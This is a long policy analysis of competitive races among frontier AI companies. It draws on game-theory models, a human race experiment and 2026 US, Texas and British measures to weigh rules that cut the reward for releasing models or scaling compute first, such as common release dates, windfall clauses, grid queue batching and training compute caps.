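Whether companies stop also depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. They race until disaster if both consider this likely, and almost certainly stop if both consider it very unlikely. At intermediate levels of suspicion, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible, and improving monitoring can at first make things worse. A company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see, and if both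 wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring removes this problem, because a company that stops knows its rival will quickly follow.

The two papers assume that there are only two companies and that each knows how dangerous each level of capability is. Real companies disagree about the danger, so one may think they are in the high-risk case while another thinks they are in the low-risk case. Each would then misread what the other is willing to do.

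### More rivals, or fewer?

In Gan's model, adding companies to the race raises the risk of catastrophe, because each company has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger. Two racing companies would put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would go as fast as possible and face an 81 percent chance.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental tasks. Companies in the paper's model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts more of them to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though reaching AGI is bad for them on average.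 Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

This critical number also affects whether giving each company more resources raises or lowers the risk that comes with arrival. The companies arrive sooner either way. The Harris School of Public Policy article reports that when there are few companies, extra resources may make them safer, because they can do more safety research as well as move faster. Limits on compute could then do harm, which is a serious objection to treating them as safe by default.

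Polborn, who co-wrote that paper, had found in an earlier model, from 2025, that the number of players has the opposite effect. In that model, each player chooses how far to loosen its safety restrictions, and disaster strikes everyone if the most reckless player crosses an unknown limit. Two players are more reckless than one, but adding a third or fourth makes them more careful. The gain from loosening restrictions slightly further is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four. It falls because a small change is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. The result holds as long as the players care more about avoiding disaster than about winning.

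The models differ mainly in how they add up the danger. In Gan's main version, the total danger is fixed, so each of ten companies is responsible for a tenth of it and cares less about its own part. In Polborn's model, a company that moves ahead of the others raises the risk for everyone and takes its own full loss into account, however many rivals it has. When Gan instead keeps the danger from each company constant, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three companies and falls after that. The total danger still rises up to five companies, the most Gan tested, because there are more sources of it.

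These models therefore don't settle whether merging frontier AI companies would make them safer. In all of them, though, companies take more risk when a lead is more decisive. In Polborn's model, if a lead is decisive enough, the players drop all restraint even when the prize is tiny compared with the harm.

### A race between people

Evidence about how people behave in such a race is rarer. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of people acted as companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which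 each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 each if the players tied. But winners and tied players could then lose everything they had earned in a setback. The risk was proportional to how often a player had chosen unsafe development, reaching 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who always had. The researchers recruited 471 people and based their main analysis on 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

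Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would choose safety more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no difference. Their prediction that people who like gambles would make more unsafe choices also failed. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, did choose unsafe development more often than the other two groups.

The clearest pattern, from an analysis the researchers had not planned, was that the odds of a person making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high when the other player had just made one. This fits the middle case in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where each company races because it expects the other to.

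The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safety, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect of being behind was slightly negative. When all players were considered together, regardless of previous choices, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development.

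The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment had no hazard externality. The researchers varied only the risk and kept the prize and the rules the same for every pair. A direct test of Gan's main result would award a 100-point prize to the first finisher in some pairs and by lottery in others, then compare how often players in each group chose safety.

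## Which rules could cut the reward for deploying first?

The US government already affects when companies release frontier models, but it has not tried to make an early release less profitable. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do during training and deployment, including hacking and helping to make biological or chemical weapons. An internal team and an outside auditor each check that this monitoring works, and independent board members make sure the company fixes any problems.

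The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". None of the four layers limits speed or changes what the first company to release a model earns, so contest sensitivity (κ) and the prize share (π) stay the same.

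### Testing before release

Government testing has more influence on release dates. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register), set up a voluntary programme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners.

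The order rules out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had to switch the models off for every customer. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model widely on 9 July, after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every company saw what happened to Anthropic.

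The executive order doesn't set the sequence in which officials test models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes officials dealing with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google separately over the summer. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the government finished its detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by 13 October.

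The order of testing could matter if testers are scarce. Suppose two companies submit models on the same day and officials spend 30 days on each, one after the other. At Gan's κ of 0.075 a month, the company they test first improves its odds against the other by about 8 percent. At the same rate, OpenAI's 13-day wait would have lowered its odds by about 3 percent. These figures are rough, because Gan chose κ for the race to a far more powerful model, not for a single release. Testing all models submitted within a set window together, as American grid operators now do with power plants, would remove the advantage of going first.

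In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants Congress to require testing of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Outside experts would test for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary programme leaves gaps if big developers decline to take part. Developers would still profit as much from passing first, but mandatory testing would create an agency that could also control release dates.

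### A common release date

To lower κ, such an agency could hold every model that passed its tests until the last day of the quarter. The FDA did something similar when it let every generic company that filed on the first day share the reward. Neither the June order nor the accord includes a common release date.

At a κ of 0.075 a month, a three-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^(3 × 0.075), or 1.25. Suppose a rule allows releases only at the end of each quarter. If company A passes the tests on 1 January and company B passes on 31 March, both release their models on 31 March and A loses its 25 percent advantage. But if B passes on 1 April, it has to wait until 30 June, and A keeps the full advantage. Without the rule, that extra day would have lowered B's odds by a quarter of one percent. The rule makes the day before the cut-off about a hundred times more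 valuable, which creates a new race to meet the deadline.

If companies can't control when in the quarter they finish, quarterly dates don't change the average lead. A company that is one month ahead will get a three-month lead one time in three, when a cut-off falls between the two finish dates, and no lead otherwise, which averages to one month. The table compares quarterly dates with a rule that makes the leader wait until a rival passes, but for no more than three months.

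| Lead when the models pass | Lead with quarterly dates | Lead if the leader waits for a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 3 months one time in three, otherwise none | None |
| 3 months | 3 months | None |
| 5 months | 6 months two times in three, otherwise 3 months | 2 months |

Batching works better on a stock exchange because a trader who wins by a microsecond takes the whole profit, so turning most wins into ties removes most of the reward. In Gan's model, however, the gain from a lead is roughly proportional to its length, and an occasional three-month lead makes up for all the ties.

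Quarterly dates would therefore help most if companies finish close together and much of the reward comes from being first by any margin, for example through publicity. There is some evidence that companies finish close together. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, notes that xAI, Google and Anthropic all released frontier models between 17 and 24 November 2025. With quarterly dates, a company that finished eight days ahead of another would release first only about 9 percent of the time.

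Making the leader wait for a rival removes short leads more reliably, but a rival with a popular older model might delay its own tests to keep the leader's better product off the market for three months.

Under either rule, a company might submit an unfinished model and improve it after the tests. The agency would have to freeze submitted models or decide how big an update needs a new test. Qi argues that freezing makes any fixed waiting period harmful. The argument assumes two companies whose AI models improve the longer they are developed, with a larger share of the market going to the first to release. Qi concludes that if each company must freeze its model and then wait, both will submit earlier by the full length of the wait, and the public will get a worse model on the same day as before.

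That conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's profit formula. A fixed wait reduces the profit from every submission date by the same proportion, so it gives a company no reason to submit sooner. The companies would freeze their models on the day they would otherwise have released them, and the public would get the same models later. With quarterly release dates, the wait varies, because a company that misses the cut-off by a day waits three months longer. Qi's concern therefore applies better to a common release date than to the fixed wait in the model.

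Qi prefers a minimum standard that a model must meet before release, however long that takes. The standard would stop companies from releasing weak models early, but a company that develops faster than its rival would still gain by meeting it first.

A common date would also delay useful products. With quarterly dates, the average model would wait about six weeks. If a new model would add a tenth to a company's quarterly sales of $17 billion, a six-week delay would postpone about $850 million in sales, and customers would lose whatever the model was worth to them beyond its price during that time. Some customers would be using it to find and fix security flaws. The agency could give them early access, as the June order does for trusted partners, but if the list of partners were long enough, early access would amount to an ordinary launch.

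The delay does more harm to the companies when they compete with open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the August framework leaves these models out. If a common release date also left them out, a closed model that waited six weeks would lose more than a third of its typical four-month lead over these free competitors.

### Use inside the company

A rule on public release doesn't stop a company's own researchers from using the model. In the example, A and B both release on 31 March, but A's researchers have already had their model for three months. If each month of use saves them a week of work, A will finish its next model three weeks sooner, which improves its odds by about 5 percent.

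The August framework might reduce this advantage. According to Axios, a company would have to keep its model in a secure place during the 30-day review, limit which employees could use it and log who did. But officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so employees could have used earlier versions for months before the review began. To remove the advantage, the limits would have to start when a model first became useful for research, and someone outside the company would have to check the logs.

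### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone knows who will earn an extremely large profit, to give part of it away. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed one for AI companies in 2020. The share given away would rise as profits grew relative to the world economy. Such a rule lowers π by an amount that depends on who receives the money.

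In Gan's main scenario, each of three companies keeps 100 whatever happens, and the winner gets another 300. The table shows three ways to halve that extra 300.

| Rule | Each company keeps | Extra for the winner | Prize share, π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 300 | 1/2 |
| Winner gives 150 to the public | 100 | 150 | 1/3 |
| All three companies split that 150 equally | 150 | 150 | 1/4 |
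| Government taxes all profits at 50 percent | 50 | 150 | 1/2 |

Sharing profits with rivals slows the race more than giving the same amount to the public, because it also gives the losers more to protect. In Gan's scenario, cutting π from a half to a quarter would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. But companies that share their profits have less reason to improve their products or lower their prices, and courts may treat the arrangement as a cartel.

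The flat tax doesn't slow the race, since it takes the same proportion from the winner as from everyone else. Amodei has suggested that taxes on AI companies could pay for income support if AI causes lasting job losses. Such a tax could spread the gains widely without reducing companies' incentive to be first. A higher rate on the largest profits would reduce π, and a government could impose it without the companies' consent.

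Voluntary limits are easier to undo. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

A company can also spend its extra revenue before it counts as profit. Anthropic made an operating loss in a quarter when it had $17 billion in sales, so a clause based on profit would have collected nothing. If the leading company spends its extra revenue on chips, it keeps the part of the reward that most extends its lead. Basing the payment on revenue would prevent this, but companies with high costs and thin margins would pay too much.

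A licensing rule would make the leader share its technology instead of its money. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to let most American companies use its existing patents for free. AI companies keep much of their important technology secret, so a similar rule would have to make the leader hand over its methods or the model itself. Each extra copy of a model gives someone another chance to steal it or remove its safeguards. A milder rule would let rivals pay to train their models on the outputs of the leader's model. Most companies' terms now forbid this kind of training. The leader could respond by charging a high fee or licensing only its older models.

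### Easier switching and several suppliers

Data portability lets customers take their records when they change supplier. It lowers κ, because a company that arrives three months late can still win customers who have already chosen someone else. Since 2003, American mobile customers have been able to keep their numbers when they switch companies, and the European Union's Data Act now requires cloud companies to help customers leave. For AI, a regulator could set a common format for saved conversations, the details a model remembers about a user, and the instructions a business has written for its agents.

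In Qi's model, even a small advantage for the first company to release greatly shortens development. The paper's numerical example gives that company 70 percent of the market. If easier switching reduced its share to 60 percent, then by the same equation companies would develop their AI models for almost twice as long before releasing them. With an even split, they would wait more than six times as long as at 70 percent. At 55 percent, they would wait less than half as long as with an even split, so a rule that removed most of the advantage would still leave much of the pressure to release early.

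Portability might change less than Qi's example implies, because customers already switch often and nobody has measured how much of the market an AI company keeps by being first. Even with portability, a business would have to test a new model on its own work. Companies could also lock customers in before a rival arrived by offering big discounts for three-year contracts.

Large customers can lower π themselves by buying from several suppliers. If a government contract worth 30 goes entirely to the best company, that company gets 30 more than the third-best. If the top three get 12, 10 and 8, the best company gets only 4 more than the third-best. The US Air Force similarly split its orders for fighter engines between General Electric and Pratt & Whitney in 1984.

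In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Splitting purchases this way reduces the reward for deploying first only slightly, since $200 million is about what Anthropic sold in a day in the third quarter of 2026. It also depends on the government treating suppliers evenly, but according to the Center for American Progress, the department has been fighting in court since February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

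A guaranteed share can make suppliers lazy or encourage them to raise prices together. The buyer can discourage both by adjusting the shares each year according to price and quality, but the more it rewards the best supplier, the more it restores the payoff from getting ahead.

### Publishing findings promptly

In Gan's model, companies that immediately publish all their capability research slow down as much as they would under a common rule, because no one can get ahead. Prompt publication therefore lowers κ. In the best-known precedent, the laboratories in the public Human Genome Project agreed in 1996 to publish new DNA sequences within 24 hours. A private competitor, Celera, could then use their data while keeping its own for paying customers. An AI company that stayed outside a sharing agreement could do the same.

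Current proposals for sharing AI research mostly cover safety findings. The June order created a clearinghouse for software flaws, the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and Amodei wants companies to report serious incidents promptly. Such sharing could make every company's models safer, but a company can report every incident and still keep to itself the research that puts it ahead.

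Publishing capability research would do more to end the contest, but it could help people misuse AI. A method that makes models better at finding security flaws is as useful to criminals as to rival companies, and nobody can withdraw it once it is public. Companies could instead share such findings only with each other, through a secure organisation. That would keep the findings from most criminals, but it would shut out smaller companies and give spies one more place to attack.

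Enforcing the agreement would be harder still. An auditor can check whether a company published a paper but may not know what the paper left out. Auditors would need access to the company's experiments, and competing companies would worry about what those auditors might pass on.

### Can rivals agree to wait?

AI companies could agree among themselves on a common release date, but American antitrust law might forbid it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, such as rivals agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could automatically condemn a coordinated pause too, since companies would be agreeing to stop developing and selling products. An agreement to hold back finished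 models until the end of the quarter would carry a similar risk.

Safety may not be a good defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 a group of engineers told the Supreme Court that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public.

Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. A 1984 ruling that he cites for the strict approach also partly supports the companies' side. The Supreme Court refused to condemn limits on televised college football automatically, because sports teams have to agree on some things before they can compete at all. It weighed the benefits and harms of the limits, though the college sports association that had set them still lost.

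Even companies with a good case might not want to test it. They could spend years in court and have to pay triple damages if they lost, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government did not.

The legal risk depends on how companies organise the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a company stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to reduce the danger. Felstead sees little risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, more if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and the most if the companies sign an agreement with each other. The promises and checks that would make a pause work are also what a court would look for as evidence of an illegal agreement.

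The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which safety agreements they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into cooperation among competitors. A law would be safer. If Congress ordered companies to stop at a certain level of capability, or to release models on the same day, obeying would not be a conspiracy. The accord offers no such protection, because it creates no legal duty.

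A pause also differs from the other rules here because it does not reduce the reward for being first. If every company stops for six months, one that was three months ahead is still three months ahead when work resumes, and κ and π are unchanged. The pause gives safety researchers more time, but companies that expect one have a reason to get ahead before it starts. If it stops only the most advanced companies, the others can catch up. Anthropic has warned that this might help the least cautious developers. It says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers in several countries did too and each could check that the others had stopped.

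Earlier attempts without such checks failed. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a letter from the Future of Life Institute asking companies to pause training for six months, and none did. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Qi quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

"Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition by AI company employees, avoids the antitrust problem by asking the US government to back an international system. American law allows competitors to lobby together for a rule they could not safely agree on in private. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

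Opponents of an American slowdown fear that it would let China take the lead. A slowdown could also cost investors money, because about 40 percent of the US stock market's value depends on expectations about AI. An international system would resolve the concern about China only if China joined and other countries could check that it was complying.

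## Which rules could cut the reward for scaling compute first?

Delaying releases does not stop a leading company from building bigger data centres, and the extra compute could turn a short lead into a long one. But outside organisations already ration much of what the company needs. Grid operators decide who connects, chipmakers decide whose orders ship first, and governments decide which countries may buy chips. Each could stop giving priority to whoever claims first, and some have begun to.

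### Five applications for one data centre

Like power plants, large data centres have to wait for engineers to study the local lines before they can connect. Nobody knows which site will be ready first, so developers apply at several. Suppose a company needs one gigawatt and each site has an independent one in three chance of connecting in time. If it applies at five sites, the chance that at least one connects in time is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87 percent, but the queues will include five gigawatts of requests for a one-gigawatt project.

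The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking requests from large users to connect more than 438 GW to the grid in June 2026, nearly 90 percent of it for data centres (Utility Dive, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*, 2026). In August the total was an estimated 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand of roughly 85 GW, set in 2023 (Walton, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*, 2026).

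ERCOT had designed its process for 8 to 15 large requests a quarter. Energy Central's *New ERCOT process aims to end ‘doom loop’ for large power users* reports that ERCOT was receiving up to 100, and that engineers had to keep repeating old studies as new requests arrived. The requests also distort planning. Recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT says these forecasts are wrong because of the flood of data centres.

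### Texas tries a batch

On 18 June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a joint study of a first group of projects, called Batch Zero, which covers sites of 75 megawatts (MW) or more. One aim is to separate out speculative projects, according to the commission's *PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers* (2026). ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) sets out the rules, which sort projects mainly by how far they had progressed by July.

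| Group | What a new project had to show | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treated as existing demand | Completed studies, land, money for grid upgrades, and either equipment orders and a customer or local approvals and building contracts | The power its studies or contract support |
| Studied in Batch Zero | Some earlier study work, land or an option on it, and security of $50,000 per MW | A yearly allocation from 2028 to 2032 |
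| Left for a later batch | Nothing further | A chance to apply later |

Developers in the first two groups must also state under oath whether they are pursuing a similar request in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. ERCOT can remove a project if the statement is false. This requirement does not cover a duplicate request in Ohio, so it applies to only some of the five applications in the example.

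The security for a one-gigawatt site is $50 million. Five duplicate requests would tie up $250 million, which costs $12.5 million a year at 5 percent interest. If the company can recover the deposits on the four sites it drops, that interest is a small price for a better chance of connecting a data centre that will hold tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The deposit mainly discourages developers who have neither money nor a customer. A fixed fee is an even weaker deterrent at this scale. Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections* puts the minimum study fee under Texas law at $100,000.

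Dividing scarce power is also harder than dividing money. Suppose a developer wants 500 MW and the lines can reliably supply 150 in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 300 in 2030. ERCOT doesn't let an allocation fall from one year to the next, so it cuts the 2028 figure to 80. Because 80 MW is below the 100 MW minimum for a normal site of this size, the developer gets nothing until 2030. The minimum keeps developers from getting a share too small to use, but it means ERCOT can't simply give everyone an equal share.

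Batching shifted the race to meeting the cut-off date. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*, reports that developers were clamouring to get into Batch Zero because it divides up the grid's current capacity, while later batches may have to wait years for new lines. Companies also lobbied to delay one cut-off, set for 4 March. The data centre developer Crusoe asked ERCOT for 1 June, and Engie and Satoshi Energy asked for 10 July.

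On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data centre connections and ordered an audit of the queue, so ERCOT delayed the batch. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm BNEF that the pause could cost projects up to $15 billion. ERCOT said it would finish the audit by December and might collect information from more than 400 large and medium-sized users, according to *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (Weber, 2026). It is therefore too early to judge whether batching works for data centres.

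Another part of the Texas rules may do more to reduce the value of an early place. A data centre can use more than its guaranteed amount of power if it agrees to cut back when the lines are full. A late arrival could then run most of the time instead of waiting for a new line. This arrangement suits training better than serving customers, because a company can save a half-trained model and resume later.

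A company can also avoid the queue by generating its own power. When xAI started its Memphis data centre in 2024, portable gas turbines supplied some of the power. According to Utility Dive, a site in Texas with no grid connection would generally fall outside ERCOT's process. Grid rules can therefore make the queue fairer, but they can't cap the compute of a company that can afford to generate its own power.

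### Washington and Britain

The federal government has not set a single national rule. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to consider standard terms for users above 20 MW, including deposits and penalties for withdrawing. In June 2026 FERC instead told most regional grid operators to write better rules themselves. This was less than the administration wanted, according to Sorg and Paullin (2026) in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, reports that Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act.

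FERC's power over data centres is limited because states regulate much of the electricity supply to customers. In October it rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM under which large users that had not brought matching new generation would lose power first. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

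*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM returned on 16 November with a proposal to study power plants and large users together in a single one-year review. This could treat a year's applicants alike, and it would let engineers match a new data centre with a new plant nearby. Applicants would still have a reason to rush for the first review if the spare capacity were allocated in it, as in Texas.

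Britain's 2025 queue reform set an easier test for data centres than for power plants. Both had to show they were ready, but the government had set no target for the number of data centres, so officials could not reject a ready project as surplus. Ofgem, the energy regulator, said in early 2026 that requests from large users had grown from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Requests for about 140 data centres totalled some 50 GW, more than the country's peak demand.

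Ofgem and the government then proposed tougher financial and readiness tests. They also proposed giving priority to strategically important projects, such as those in "AI Growth Zones", which are areas the government picks for data centres. Such priority reduces the advantage of applying early, but it also makes a minister's favour more valuable, just as officials' favour became more valuable when they held hearings on radio licences.

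### How chipmakers choose customers

When chips are scarce, a supplier can raise the price until demand falls to match supply. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has also chosen among its customers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and to avoid sending them to data centres that weren't ready. This is a private readiness requirement, but Nvidia doesn't publish its terms and nobody can appeal. Later that year Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told analysts that he and Elon Musk had begged Huang over dinner to sell them more chips.

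Prepaying gives a buyer a firmer claim on chips than a dinner with the supplier does. The buyer pays before the chips are made, and the supplier reserves part of its production and can use the money to expand. Nvidia prepays its own suppliers, including about $1.6 billion in 2021 under a long-term agreement. The buyer normally gets a quantity and a delivery period, but not priority over every other customer, and it may have to pay for chips it no longer wants.

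Chipmakers could also batch a month's orders and cut them all by the same proportion, but buyers would then exaggerate their needs. Suppose there are 100 chips and two companies each need 60. If both order 60, each gets 50. If one orders 90 instead, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. The researchers Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this "shortage gaming" in 1997. The problem is similar to that of the five applications, and so is the remedy. Buyers would pay a deposit on every chip they order and lose it if they cancel.

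Governments can override a supplier's choice of which orders to fill first. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, American officials have given some orders a rating that puts them ahead of unrated ones. If they rated orders for AI chips this way, the first company to order would gain less, but companies would compete for the rating.

### Quotas for countries

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the "diffusion rule", which divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy hardly any. Most other countries, including India and Poland, would each have had a cap equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and companies that met security conditions could get more.

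One clause of the US AI Diffusion Rule resembled a holding cap. It would have barred an approved American cloud company from putting more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside a group of allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, so there is no evidence of how the caps would have worked.

A country cap would have limited how much compute a country could accumulate, but not ended competition within it. If officials had filled India's cap in the order applications arrived, Indian companies would have had a new reason to apply early. The rule also left American companies free to race each other at home.

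Proposals to serve American buyers first have the same limit. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer chips to Americans before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its 2025 defence bill, but Congress dropped it that December. A month later, the Commerce Department adopted a milder version in a rule that made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. Sellers had to certify that these exports would not delay American orders, and the total could not exceed half of what they had sold in the United States. Such rules may widen America's lead over China, but they do not slow the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and may speed it up by giving both more chips.

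### Ceilings on training

Some people want a limit on computing power that binds every company. In March 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and to lower the cap as training methods improved. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 arithmetic operations for training each model, plus a limit on how fast a model may run. Later that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty with a training cap of 10^24 operations.

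Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The treaty would have banned that model, while Aguirre's ceiling would allow one trained with fifty times as many operations.

A cap on the compute used to train each model reduces the reward for having the most chips, because a company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can't train a model ten times as large. But the company can still train ten models at the cap, or run more experiments and reach the cap sooner. To remove that advantage, an authority would have to limit each company's total compute, and it would then need a rule for dividing compute among companies.

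### Four companies and 100 units

Suppose the authority allows 100 units of training compute a year. Company A wants 60, B wants 50, C wants 30 and D wants 20, or 160 in all. Each unit is worth 9 to A, 7 to B, 8 to C and 6 to D, and they would bid those amounts in an auction. Last year they used 50, 30, 15 and 5 units respectively.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total value to the companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
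| First come, first served, largest company first | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 820 |
| First come, first served, smallest company first | 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 710 |
| Past use | 50 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 810 |
| Equal quotas, unused permits passed on | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 20 | 760 |
| Lottery for places in line, on average | 37.5 | 30.8 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 782 |
| Auction without a holding limit | 60 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 850 |
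| Auction with a limit of 40 each | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 810 |

Under first come, first served, A gets everything it wants if it applies first and nothing if it applies last. Applying first is therefore worth up to 540 to A, so A would spend heavily to do it.

Permits based on past use remove that race, as long as the authority counts only years that have already ended. If A expects this year's use to decide its permits for the next ten years, one extra unit now would raise its share from 50 to about 50.5 percent. The extra half-unit a year would be worth 45 over the decade, ignoring interest. A, like a fishing crew in a qualifying year, might therefore train models it had no use for.

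With equal quotas, each company starts with 25. D needs only 20, and the other three share its spare 5. No company gains by applying early or exaggerating its needs, unless it can resell permits. But A might split into two companies to collect two quotas. The authority would also have to decide whether a university or a start-up with no model should get a quota.

The lottery sets the order in which the companies choose, so applying early gains them nothing. But a company that asks for more gets more on average, so all four would exaggerate their needs unless they had to pay for what they received.

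Suppose every winner in the auction pays the highest losing bid for each unit. Without a limit, A takes 60 units, C takes 30 and B gets the last 10. With a limit of 40, A's other 20 units go to B, and the total value falls by 40. B's losing bid of 7 sets the price, so the public receives 700. B could do better by asking for only 30 units, because D's bid of 6 would then set the price. The public would then receive 600.

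The value column can also be misleading, because a bid includes whatever a company hopes to gain by beating its rivals. If A would pay 6 for a unit's ordinary uses and another 3 to stay ahead of B, the extra 3 comes mostly at B's expense. An auction without a limit may therefore give the most compute to the company with the strongest reason to race.

### Resale and unused permits

If companies can resell permits freely and there is no holding limit, A, C and B end up with 60, 30 and 10 under every rule in the table, because any other owner of a permit would earn more by selling it to A. The allocation rule then determines only who collects the money, and first come, first served would still cause a race because early applicants could sell what they got. A holding limit must therefore cover resale, along with subsidiaries, partners and rented cloud computers. A complete ban on resale would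 be simpler, but it would leave C with 15 units under the past-use rule, even if B had units it no longer needed.

A use-it-or-lose-it rule stops companies from hoarding permits to block rivals, but it works badly when a company leaves permits unused out of caution. Suppose B holds 30 permits and, after a worrying safety test, wants to use only 15 this year. If it must use 80 percent to keep its allocation, it has to use 24, which means running 9 more units of training than it wanted. Airlines have flown empty planes to keep their airport slots under a similar rule.

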